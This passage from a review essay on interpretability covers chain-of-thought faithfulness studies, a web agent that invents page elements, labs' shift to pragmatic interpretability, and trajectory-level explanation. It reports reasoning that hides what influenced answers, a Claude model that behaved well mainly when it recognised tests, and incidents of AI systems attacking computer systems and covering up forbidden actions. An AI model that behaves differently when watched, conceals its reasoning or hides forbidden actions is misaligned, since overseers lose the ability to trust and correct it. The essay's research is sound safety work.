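3. Generate 100 continuations and count how many give the hinted answer.

With the hint gone from the prompt, later tokens could not attend to it, so only the written text could carry its influence.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a July 2025 post by the same team, illustrates the procedure with a trace of 30 sentences. Given none of them, the model might produce the hinted answer 10 per cent of the time. Given the first eight, it might do so 30 per cent of the time, an increase of 20 percentage points.

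In the 40 real traces, the share usually rose gradually, and Macar and colleagues found no single turning point. Part of the rise would have happened without any hint, because the researchers chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and that answer must become more likely at some point in any such trace. The gradual shape is more informative than the rise itself, and so is the model's not immediately rejecting the biased reasoning when the hint was gone.

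Comparing all the traces gives more direct evidence of the hint's effect. The word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint, so the model probably reconsidered its reasoning less. The team tested this explanation and found that it could not account for the whole effect. In further tests, the sentences that most increased the share of hinted answers tended to be those the hint had made more likely.

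Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. At each step, a model chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to backtrack, and the hint slightly changes the odds of each choice. They suggest that a hint might raise a token's probability from 10 to 15 per cent, but call this a hunch they had not systematically tested. Such reasoning is hard to spot. When the team asked other models to find the flaw in a hinted trace, the weaker ones found none. Stronger models often accepted the reasoning too, even though they could easily answer the question on their own.

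Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their résumé experiment, which put the same résumé under names suggesting different ethnicities and genders. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason. Differences in which kinds of sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. This figure comes from a regression, which is weaker evidence than resampling, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

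### How small shifts add up

An illustrative calculation shows why a graph of one token could miss such an effect. Suppose a trace has 30 steps, and the hint adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the hinted answer at each one. Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability, so a probability of 0.50 has log-odds of zero. Starting from there, the probability after n steps is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × n))

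| Steps with a shift of 0.1 | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.95 |

Each step alone moves the probability only from 0.50 to about 0.525, but together they move it to about 0.95. The calculation assumes that the shifts add. In a real trace, the model might backtrack and undo several of them, or one biased sentence might make the next one redundant.

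The result also depends on all the shifts going in the same direction. If each of the 30 were equally likely to favour or oppose the hinted answer, they would typically add up to only about 0.55 either way, which would move the probability to about 0.63 or 0.37. A graph of one token might show a weak influence from the hint, if pruning didn't remove it, but could not show whether the hint had the same effect at the other 29 steps. A graph of the final answer would probably lead back mostly to the sentences just before it, which already contain the bias.

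### Through the text or straight to the answer

The transplant experiment measures only the influence that passes through the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured this and the hint's direct effect on the answer, using reasoning that did not appear to mention the hint. They compared the probability P of the hinted answer under different combinations of question and reasoning:

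direct effect = P(hinted question, ordinary reasoning) − P(ordinary question, ordinary reasoning)

indirect effect = P(ordinary question, hinted reasoning) − P(ordinary question, ordinary reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" here means reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint.

They tested three small models from the Llama and Gemma families on three sets of questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero in every case, and often about as large as the direct effect. When the hint was in the question's metadata, which gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. A third kind of hint used black squares to mark the correct options in some example questions and the suggested option in the real one. With this hint, the indirect effect was generally larger. So the better explanation seems to depend partly on the hint.

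Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, was an exception, because its reasoning under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely. A language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, but it detected only 31 per cent of the mentions, so some of the traces counted as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint often makes an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a network. As evidence, they show that if Gemma generates 16 traces after a professor's hint, the chance that at least one mentions it is close to 90 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the chance of at least one mention always grows with the number of attempts. A model that mentioned the hint in 13 per cent of its traces, independently each time, would reach about the same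 figure, and we could learn little from those mentions about what produced the answer in the other 87 per cent.

They also looked for the hint inside the network using the logit lens, which converts vectors from intermediate layers into token scores. Words from the hint, such as "professor", sometimes ranked among the top five tokens even when none appeared in the written reasoning. This often happened near the word "answer", at words such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. These locations fit the idea that a hint can affect the reasoning at many points, but the logit lens does not show that the network used the information there.

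### When the model cannot answer without reasoning

If a model merely writes a justification for an answer it already has, it should be able to give the same answer without writing any reasoning. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, therefore looked at cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the answer directly. They tested four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families on difficult tasks, including medical diagnosis, and removed one piece of information at a time from the question. From the change in how often the model gave the answer, they calculated

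minimum share influenced = (rate with the information − rate without it) / rate with the information

For example, if removing mention of a patient's sex lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 50 to 40 per cent, that information must have influenced at least 20 per cent of the correct diagnoses. On a difficult diagnosis task, the measured minimum was 19 per cent for the patient's sex and 24 per cent for a clinical attribute. The models almost never mentioned either influence.

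Sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, so its influence was not necessarily a mistake. The result still shows that post-hoc justification can't explain every omission, but it doesn't establish that the influence was spread over many steps. A model might need written reasoning to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take account of the patient's sex in a single forward pass. Bürger and colleagues also report omissions in a stricter test, where the model could not process the influence separately from its written reasoning. These omissions are closer to nudging, because they can occur when the information slightly biases many forward passes devoted to other parts of the task.

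### Circuits for a whole trace

The detector in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, from May 2026, is an attempt to use circuits on whole traces. It works on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as follows:

1. In each sentence, select a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence or what came next.
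2. Trace an attribution graph back from the last of these tokens and compress it into a vector. Link the vectors for all the sentences into an internal graph of the trace.
3. Build a second graph in the same way, using the average of the model's layer-15 vectors for each sentence, to represent the written reasoning.
4. Measure how badly the two graphs match, and classify the trace as unfaithful if the mismatch is above a threshold.

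The researchers trained and tested the detector on human labels from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), which covers two kinds of unfaithfulness. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer.

Accuracy across the four sets ranged from 69 per cent, on logic questions, to 78 per cent. A language model that judged only the text scored between 53 and 74 per cent. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, ranged from 61 to 80 per cent. Selecting tokens also made the method practical. It traced 62 to 69 per cent fewer tokens than an earlier approach, which traced every token and ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

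The results cover only one model, and the paper's two results tables appear to swap the scores for mathematics and biology. The detector also transferred poorly between mathematics and the other subjects, with F1 scores usually less than half those of a detector trained on the target subject.

A more basic problem is that the people who labelled the traces saw only the text, not the model's computation. Both graphs come from the model's internal vectors, and training adjusts the graphs until the mismatch between them predicts those labels. A high score therefore shows that the detector agrees with human judgements, but is only indirect evidence that it has found a gap between the text and the computation. The detector may also miss nudged reasoning because it uses only the most influential tokens in each sentence.

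### When the answer is settled

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point after which further reasoning no longer affects the answer. They interrupted three open reasoning models after every sentence, made them answer immediately, and recorded the models' confidence as the probability of the most likely answer token. The commitment boundary is the sentence after which confidence rises the most.

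In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest in the same trace. Depending on the task, the boundary came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through this model's reasoning, but only 13 to 23 per cent for Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. After the boundary, the models often expressed doubt and checked their work, but confidence in the final answer stayed high. Scalena and colleagues call this later reasoning epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

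They tested this by slightly changing some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. In one condition, they changed numbers before the boundary and deleted everything after it. In the other, they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes before the boundary | Answer survived changes after the boundary |
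|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier reasoning clearly matters more, but "epiphenomenal" is too strong a word for the later reasoning. Changing half the later numbers altered 28 per cent of the answers, so the model must still have been using that part of the text. The comparison is also uneven, because the model had correct early reasoning to use in the second condition but no correct later reasoning to use in the first.

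The researchers then trained probes to detect, from the model's internal vectors, when it had settled on its final answer. On mathematics problems, stopping the reasoning at the probe's first signal saved 39 per cent of the tokens and kept 89 per cent of the full accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26 per cent and kept 98 per cent. The model's internal vectors therefore contain usable information about whether its answer is settled, but the probes do not show which circuit produces that information.

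A sudden commitment does not necessarily contradict the gradual effect of a hint, because the two studies measured different things. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence in its answer. They also recorded only the answer the model favoured when interrupted, so they could miss a sentence that made another answer more likely but not the favourite. Macar and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning and counted all the answers. Scalena and colleagues did not test hints, but if hints mainly affect which answer a model settles on, most of their influence should come before the boundary.

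### Whether the explanations conflict

The cosine problem and the multiple-choice questions seem to differ. Claude could calculate the number it needed from the suggested answer with one easy division, and it had no other way to find that number. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had real arguments to weigh on each multiple-choice question, so a hint could affect which ones it brought up. Macar and colleagues accept that their traces are partly post-hoc, but point out that more than 80 per cent of the time, a hint doesn't change the model's answer. They take this as a sign that the model is still reasoning about the question.

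The transplant experiment could help tell the two cases apart. If someone moved Claude's 0.8 into a prompt without the suggested answer, the model would only have to multiply it by 5 to get 4. The share of answers matching the hint should then jump at that step instead of rising gradually, and researchers would know which token to trace.

The explanations would conflict only if one of them had to cover every unmentioned hint. Even a gradual effect builds up over individual forward passes that each make some words slightly more likely, and a circuit could in principle explain any one of those passes. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that this limits a hidden influence, because to favour a useful sentence the model must compute within a single forward pass that the sentence supports the hinted answer. Working this out in writing would reveal the influence.

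The attribution graph explains why "8" was likely, and because that digit determines the rest of the calculation, the graph also explains most of that rollout. The transplant experiment and the comparisons by Zaman and Srivastava and by Bürger and colleagues explain how a hint or other information changes the distribution of answers. They can't show whether it changed the answer in a particular rollout, because the model sometimes gives the same answer without it. Finding that out would require a counterfactual like those Ravfogel and colleagues generated, with the hint removed and the random draws unchanged.

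## An agent that acts on a web page element that does not exist

An agent takes in new text at every step, unlike a model answering an exam question, which receives all its outside text, including any hint, before it starts to reason. The agent reads a web page or a program's output and writes an action, then software carries out the action and sends back the result. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested how far the standard methods for studying a model's internals can explain failures in this loop. They chose an easily recognised failure, in which the agent tries to use a part of a web page that does not exist.

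### A search box that is not there

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers, and worked on live websites. At each step, its prompt contained the task, up to three of its previous steps, a simplified version of the current page and a list of available actions. The model had to write one sentence of thought and then copy an action from the list. Within that action, it could change only the text to type or the option to select, and a short explanation. The agent could take at most ten steps per task.

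Aghzal and colleagues count an action as hallucinated if it does not appear in the list. One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a used-car site. The agent tried to type into a search box that was not in the list. It could have clicked the "Shop" link, which opens the inventory. Across 300 tasks, the agent produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6 per cent of them were hallucinated. That rate is weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026, which run on far stronger models. However, Aghzal and colleagues note that even frontier models have invented page elements when limited to a few types of action.

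The definition also covers plain copying errors, but the most common pattern was an invented element with a name like "Search", "Explore" or "Find". The logit lens showed that, as the model named the element, layers 21 to 27 favoured words such as "Search" and "Enter" in hallucinated cases and words from the real page in valid ones. In layer 24 the top word was often the Chinese word for "search", which the English word replaced in later layers. The model therefore seems to have represented the general idea of searching before producing a word for it, rather than misreading a name on the page.

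### No small set of components

To look for a circuit, Aghzal and colleagues started with valid actions and disturbed one component at a time at the point where the model names the element. They multiplied an MLP layer's output by ten or added random noise to an attention head. Most of these changes had little effect, and the invalid actions that did result were unlike the model's natural errors. Amplifying layer 15 turned a real name into "VA R-1000000000" followed by similar text, while a natural error reads like "Search make, model, or keyword". This kind of test can find components the model needs to copy a name, but those may not be the components that lead it to invent a search box.

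The researchers also changed components in groups, strengthening attention heads and weakening MLP layers, because earlier work had reduced other kinds of hallucination this way. The best of about 40 combinations corrected fewer than a tenth of the hallucinated actions. The researchers conclude that the computation is spread over many components.

Activation patching suggested that the list of actions was the most important part of the prompt. In cases where the model wrote "Search", adding noise to the list cut the probability of that word to 0.33, while adding noise to the task description left it at 0.67. After noise was added to the list, restoring the original vector in the last layer raised the probability by 0.36. This was by far the largest recovery, but it is weak evidence of where the computation happens, because that vector almost completely determines the next token. Restoring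 a single layer's attention output recovered at most 0.075, and restoring a single layer's MLP output recovered at most 0.067.

The experiment shows that the list of web actions matters, but not which of its many properties led to "Search". By contrast, if a researcher replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum in a sentence and the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome, it is obvious that the model was using the landmark. The source of the element's name also varied among valid actions. In half of them, the agent had already used the same element at an earlier step and could recover the name from its history when noise had corrupted the list. A circuit averaged over all the valid steps would mix the route through the list with the route through the history.

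### A warning before the first word

Simple probes did much better than the search for components. Aghzal and colleagues trained them to tell hallucinated from valid actions using the residual stream at three points: the end of the prompt, the start of the field that identifies the element, and the start of the element's name. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would score a random hallucinated case above a random valid one 80 per cent of the time.

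The researchers take this as a sign that the model is already committed to the error. They may be right, but a probe could reach the same score by detecting situations in which this agent often fails, such as a page with nothing to search. The later probes were more accurate, even in the first layer, but by then the model has written its thought and the type of action, which may make the error much easier to predict.

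To test whether the direction found by a probe has any effect on the action, they steered the model along it:

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

new h = h + α × v

Here w is the vector of the probe's weights, σ is the spread of each entry of the residual stream in the training data, and α is the strength of the push. The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions.

| Change to the model | Hallucinated actions corrected | Valid actions spoiled |
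|---|---|---|
| Triple all heads in layer 22, halve MLP layers 22 to 24 | 8.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, and triple all heads in layer 27 | 5.9% | 27.6% |
| Steer at the end of the prompt | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Steer at the start of the element field | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| The same, with the actions in a different format | 58.1% | 7.0% |

Steering at the start of the element field worked very well, but this was the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only 41 hallucinated actions. Doubling the strength corrected none of the hallucinated actions and spoiled almost every valid one. For the last row, the researchers replaced the list in JSON, a structured data format, with an ordinary numbered list, and the direction lost about a third of its effect. They conclude that the direction is entangled with the format. That is fair, but it must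 also capture something about the errors themselves, because it still corrects more than half of them.

A sparse autoencoder did not help. This is a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few features out of a very large set, here 64 out of 131,072. The features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted words unrelated to either. Aghzal and colleagues suspect that features learned from ordinary text miss concepts that matter only when a model acts. They conclude that their methods as a whole can detect the agent's decision in advance and steer the agent away from failure, but cannot explain how the model makes that decision.

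### One wrong step and the steps before it

All these experiments start from a prompt at one step. The agent's run as a whole alternates between two processes:

action(t) = sampled from the model, given the task, recent steps, page(t) and list(t)

page(t+1) = the website's response to action(t)

A circuit could in principle explain the first line. Suppose the agent in the CarMax task clicked on a link about car loans and, two steps later, tried to use a search box that did not exist on a page with no cars to browse. A complete circuit for "Search" would explain why the word was likely on that page. It would not explain why the agent was on that page, which was a result of the earlier click on car loans. By the study's definition, that click was a valid action.

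This agent is easier to follow than a long reasoning trace in one respect, because software rebuilds the prompt at every step and the key-value cache from step 2 is not carried into step 3. Any influence of step 2 on step 3 must therefore pass through the agent's recorded steps or the state of the website, and a researcher can read both.

Experiments are much harder, though. Aghzal and colleagues tried to build matched pairs of runs by removing the valid action that the agent had chosen at its first step and then running the agent again. The agent hallucinated in only 38 per cent of the new runs. At the next step, it chose the same action in the old and new runs 28 per cent of the time, and the pages had an average word overlap of 0.52 (the number of words in both pages divided by the number in either). The two runs were therefore too different for activation patching after a single action.

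Resampling has a similar problem. A researcher can restart a reasoning trace at any sentence because only the text needs to be restored. To restart an agent at step 5, the website must also return to its state at step 5, but a live shop may have sold the car since then. Ravfogel and colleagues' counterfactuals reuse the original random draws, and for an agent they would also have to hold the website's behaviour fixed.

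Errors can also accumulate over longer runs. If every step carried an independent 32.6 per cent risk of a hallucinated action, about 2 per cent of ten-step runs would contain none. With a 1 per cent risk, about 13 per cent of 200-step runs would contain none. Real errors are not independent. Aghzal and colleagues cite research on coding agents in which an early misdiagnosis of a bug shaped later repairs, and on tool-using agents that could not recover after choosing the wrong tool. But in their own reruns, hallucinations did not accumulate steadily. Compared with the original runs, the hallucination rate was 8.5 and 6.7 percentage points lower at the next two steps and 12.1 points higher at the one after.

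The length of the prompt also makes the agent's behaviour harder to explain. Every step brings a new page and a new list of actions, so the prompt for one short action can be far longer than the couplet or the arithmetic problem that took several attribution graphs to explain.

The study makes some progress on one of the three questions, why a token was likely given the text so far, by showing where a warning appears and that the list contributes. Steering shows how to change the distribution of single actions, but the researchers did not report whether a steered agent finished more of its tasks. It is still unknown why a particular run ended up on a page where it would fail. The researchers think progress will require test environments in which the true cause of a failure is known, features learned from agents' own records, and ways to follow a plan as it forms over several steps.

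### Two laboratories change direction

By then, two of the leading interpretability teams had moved away from circuits as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team would instead pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable proxy task for each, and try the simplest method first.

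They gave several reasons. More capable models had made new questions possible to study, and they were disappointed with the progress of full reverse-engineering. According to Google DeepMind, most existing techniques also struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought.

Their own experience with sparse autoencoders influenced them heavily. For much of 2024 they had improved these networks by measuring how accurately a few features could rebuild a vector, without learning much about what the features were useful for. They then ran practical tests, expecting classifiers built on these features to do better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought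 of, but do worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want. The web agent fits the second case quite well.

The example they found most persuasive came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, but it was also very good at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its internal vectors for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The experiment didn't require a circuit, but without one it is hard to rule out that the subtraction changed other things too.

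In a companion post, Google DeepMind explained why methods for one forward pass do not directly extend to reasoning models. A circuit for a long text would need one node for the model writing "wait" and another for "wait" already being in the text, with a random sampling step between them. The team considers the problem tractable and recommends resampling, as in *Thought Anchors*, to find the steps worth studying.

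*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a shift by the Anthropic team that produced the attribution graphs for rhymes and line breaks. The team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of networks through their components. It now favours research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

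One of Lindsey's reasons is that models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is a series of incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision. The blackmail experiments used resampling to approach such questions, but resampling can only detect causes that affect the sentences the model writes.

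### Reading a whole turn at once

A sparse autoencoder normally describes one token at a time. With 64 active features per token, a message of 1,000 tokens produces 64,000 activations at a single layer, and many of them concern punctuation or the choice of a particular word. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried averaging first. They take the residual stream at one layer for every token in a turn, meaning one message by the user or the model, and train the autoencoder on the average:

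turn vector = (h(1) + h(2) + … + h(n)) / n

The same message then yields 64 activations instead of 64,000.

In one test, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The strongest features for single tokens were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature for the whole turn was about wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what someone reviewing the transcript would want to know. The researchers trained both autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the model behind the web agent, and the features remained useful for turns 150 times longer than the average in training.

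Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two kinds of description, and preferred the turn's features as a complete description of a message 77 per cent of the time. When it had to pick the right message from ten, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time with the turn's features and 95 per cent of the time with single-token features, which often contain exact phrases. These results are preliminary, and the judge was a language model.

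The average discards the order of events. A feature with an activation of 50 on one token out of 1,000 adds only 0.05 to the average, while a feature with an activation of 1 on every token adds 1. Averaging therefore works well for detecting a persistent state, such as suspicion of being in a test, but poorly for finding the one word where an agent went wrong. Unlike a circuit, the average also does not show which components produced a feature or whether the feature affected what the model wrote next.

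### Reading what the model might say

The Jacobian lens still examines individual tokens and layers, but only to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Unlike the logit lens, which applies the network's final conversion into token scores directly to a vector from a middle layer, the Jacobian lens accounts for the usual effect of the layers in between.

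A Jacobian is a table of slopes. It records how much a small change in each number of the residual stream, at some layer and position, would change each number in the output. If a certain number raises the score of "search" at a rate of 2 at one position and 4 at another, its average slope over the two is 3. The lens averages over a large number of positions, which leaves one linear map per layer:

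J(ℓ) = average over positions of ∂output / ∂h(ℓ)

readout at layer ℓ = J(ℓ) × h(ℓ)

The readout ranks tokens by how strongly the vector would typically promote them. At the end of the web agent's prompt, it might show "search" before the model writes anything, but Aghzal and colleagues did not try it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the finding that the concepts a model can report seem to sit in a band of middle layers.

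Some positions have very noisy slopes that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) therefore sort the vectors into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. The weights mostly exclude the bad clusters. This version more reliably finds the intermediate results of a model's reasoning.

Even a clean readout omits most of a circuit. It does not identify the heads that brought "search" to that position, and showing that the model later used the concept requires a separate intervention. The readout also relies on the later layers treating this vector as they treat most others, which is least certain on unusual prompts. It may entirely miss a concept that no single token expresses.

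In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid that last limit by training one copy of a model to describe a vector in sentences and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The descriptions may be partly invented, so the researchers checked such findings with other methods.

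### The case for full reverse-engineering

Nanda and colleagues do not think that ambitious work should stop, and they accept that it might succeed with more time. Its supporters want something that probes and lenses are unlikely to provide, and the forum question *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives the example of a guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs. A probe with an AUC of 0.80 is useful for catching errors but cannot support such a guarantee. No circuit described so far could support one either, because even the best circuits leave part of the behaviour unexplained.

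The web agent case gives a more modest reason to understand the mechanism: it is very useful to know in advance when a safety measure will fail. The agent's steering direction lost a third of its effect when the list changed format, and the researchers discovered this only by testing it. Someone who understood the mechanism might have predicted the loss, much as Gurnee and colleagues predicted that "@@" would disrupt the line counter.

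Researchers also disagree about how to judge research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if internal methods must always beat simple baselines on a practical task, work will be selected for beating those baselines, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A reply to Nanda and colleagues' post illustrates the objection with Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Nanda and colleagues do leave room for curiosity, but in his talk Nanda recommended checking after about two weeks whether it has led to anything testable. That would have been too short for some of the circuits in the earlier sections. Basic findings have also had unexpected uses. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

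Google DeepMind's team changed direction partly because reverse-engineering had been slow, but it could become faster. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are interpretable as they are, and AI agents can run the experiments, a full account of one forward pass may become feasible. That account would explain an agent's choice of "Search" on a given page. Explaining how the agent reached that page would still require a record of its earlier actions and the website's responses.

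## Whether a generation needs its own level of explanation

Kelly (2026), in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, argues that circuits are the wrong kind of thing to explain some properties of a whole generation, so finding more circuits will never be enough. If so, researchers need a separate level of explanation for trajectories, the sequences of states that a model passes through as it writes. Alternatively, the gap between explaining one forward pass and explaining a whole generation could be a practical problem that better records and more computing power will reduce.

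### What circuits might leave out

Kelly is concerned with modes of behaviour, such as apologising, refusing or writing formally, and with three properties they may have:

- Persistence: a model that has started apologising keeps apologising.
- Thresholds: several mild attempts to stop the apologies have no effect, then a slightly stronger one ends them at once.
- Path dependence: how hard it is to stop the apologies depends on how they began.

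He argues that a circuit turns an input into an output and has no modes. The usual description of generation has no modes either, because the program just applies the same function to a slightly longer text at every step. Neither gives researchers a way to ask whether a mode is harder to leave than to enter.

Since 2022, writers on language models have made a related distinction between a simulator and what it simulates. The network resembles a law of physics, and the characters in its text resemble the things the law governs. One network can write both a loyal servant and a thief, so a character's goals need not be the network's goals. This is a good reason to describe characters in their own terms, but the network still produces every word they speak.

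Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, make a broader case for starting with higher-level properties. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to omit unusual cases, and these often carry the risks. They cite a months-long study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers found a group of components involved in one task, but these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, for example to make a model more honest.

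The argument from size is strongest against explaining everything a model does. An explanation of one behaviour can be short, as the indirect-object circuit shows. Higher-level descriptions also omit unusual cases, probably more of them than circuit explanations do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view, that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. The comparison with weather is useful, but pressure and temperature are good variables because physicists have equations that connect them, and nobody has similar equations for honesty. A pattern across many neurons can also describe a single forward pass, so the case for higher-level properties does not by itself show that a generation needs its own level of explanation.

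### The asymmetry coefficient

To make his idea testable, Kelly proposes measuring how hard it is to enter and leave a mode M. A probe on the model's internal vectors gives a score for how far the model is in the mode at each step, and the researcher chooses a threshold for that score. The measurement then compares two pushes along the same direction in the residual stream:

A = R(out) / R(in)

R(in), the resistance to entering a mode, is the length of the smallest steering vector that takes the score above the threshold within a fixed number of tokens. R(out), the resistance to leaving it, is the length of the smallest vector that brings the score back below the threshold. The coefficient A is R(out) divided by R(in), so if entering an apologetic mode takes a vector of length 2 and leaving it takes one of length 6, A is 3. Kelly writes A as a function of the vector's length, but this seems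 unnecessary, since each resistance is already the smallest length that works.

He uses the coefficient, along with the way the score falls as the push grows, to separate four accounts of why modes persist.

| Account | Why the mode persists | Predicted A | Predicted exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | The text so far makes more of the same likely | About 1 | Smooth |
| Training | Training rewarded entering some modes more than leaving them | Above 1 only for modes such as refusal | Smooth, but harder than entry |
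| Inertia | Each new token in the mode reinforces it | Above 1 | Gradual |
| Trajectory dynamics | The mode is a stable region with a barrier around it | Above 1 for all kinds of mode | Sudden, past a threshold |

Kelly presents this as a proposal and reports no measurements of his own. He cites experiments by others, including one in which a steering vector at first pulled models off task, but they recovered while the steering was still on. He accepts that none of this evidence can distinguish his account from the others.

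The proposed test might not separate them either. Suppose that a push of one unit changes the log-odds of apologising by 1, and that the threshold is a probability of 50 per cent. Before the first apology, the log-odds are −2. After three apologetic paragraphs, they are 6, because the text now makes another apology very likely. Then R(in) is 2, R(out) is 6 and A is 3, although nothing is at work except the text and the softmax function. The exit also looks sudden:

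| Push against the mode | Probability of another apology |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 98% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 8 | 12% |

Kelly answers this kind of objection by saying that a curved probability surface produces a smooth change, while a true barrier produces a discontinuous one. But a steep curve and a jump are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Decoding alone can also create a real jump. For example, top-p sampling makes a repetition loop impossible to leave when the probability of continuing it is above a fixed threshold.

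He considers path dependence the strongest test. Two runs would reach the same behavioural state by different routes, with matched contexts, and the researcher would check whether one was harder to push out of that state. If "matched" means that the texts are identical, an ordinary transformer will have identical keys and values in both runs, so no difference is possible. If the texts are only similar, the model can attend to the differences between them, which might explain any difference in resistance. The test could work after an intervention, because a steering vector can leave altered keys and values in the cache even when the words are the same. A difference in resistance would then show that the cache carries a trace of the steering, which is a weaker claim than that the model has a landscape of stable regions.

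*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measured path dependence in an agent with an added running score for emotional tone. The measure was the area between the score's path as it fell and its path as it recovered, which is zero if the two paths coincide. The area was 4.36 when the score carried over from step to step, 6.85 when it also had moderate momentum, and 21.19 when it had strong momentum. A version without a stored score had an area of zero by construction. These figures describe the added score, so they are not evidence that a language model has a similar memory by itself.

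### Small changes that alter a whole text

If generation is a dynamical process, one can ask whether it is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between two starting states grow exponentially. The usual test compares two nearly identical starts and fits

distance at time t ≈ distance at the start × exp(λt)

where a positive λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is a sign of chaos. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, applied this to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They added tiny random vectors to the embeddings of a prompt, the vectors that enter the first layer, and let the model answer with greedy decoding, so that no random draws were involved. At every step they compared the newest token's vectors x and y from the two runs, using the cosine distance:

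distance = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

This is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular.

In about 90 per cent of the pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens at first, and the distance between their vectors sometimes shrank. The distance jumped when the runs first produced different tokens. Smooth exponential growth usually fitted the data poorly, so the researchers also counted the tokens before the first difference. They conclude that language models show hallmarks of chaos.

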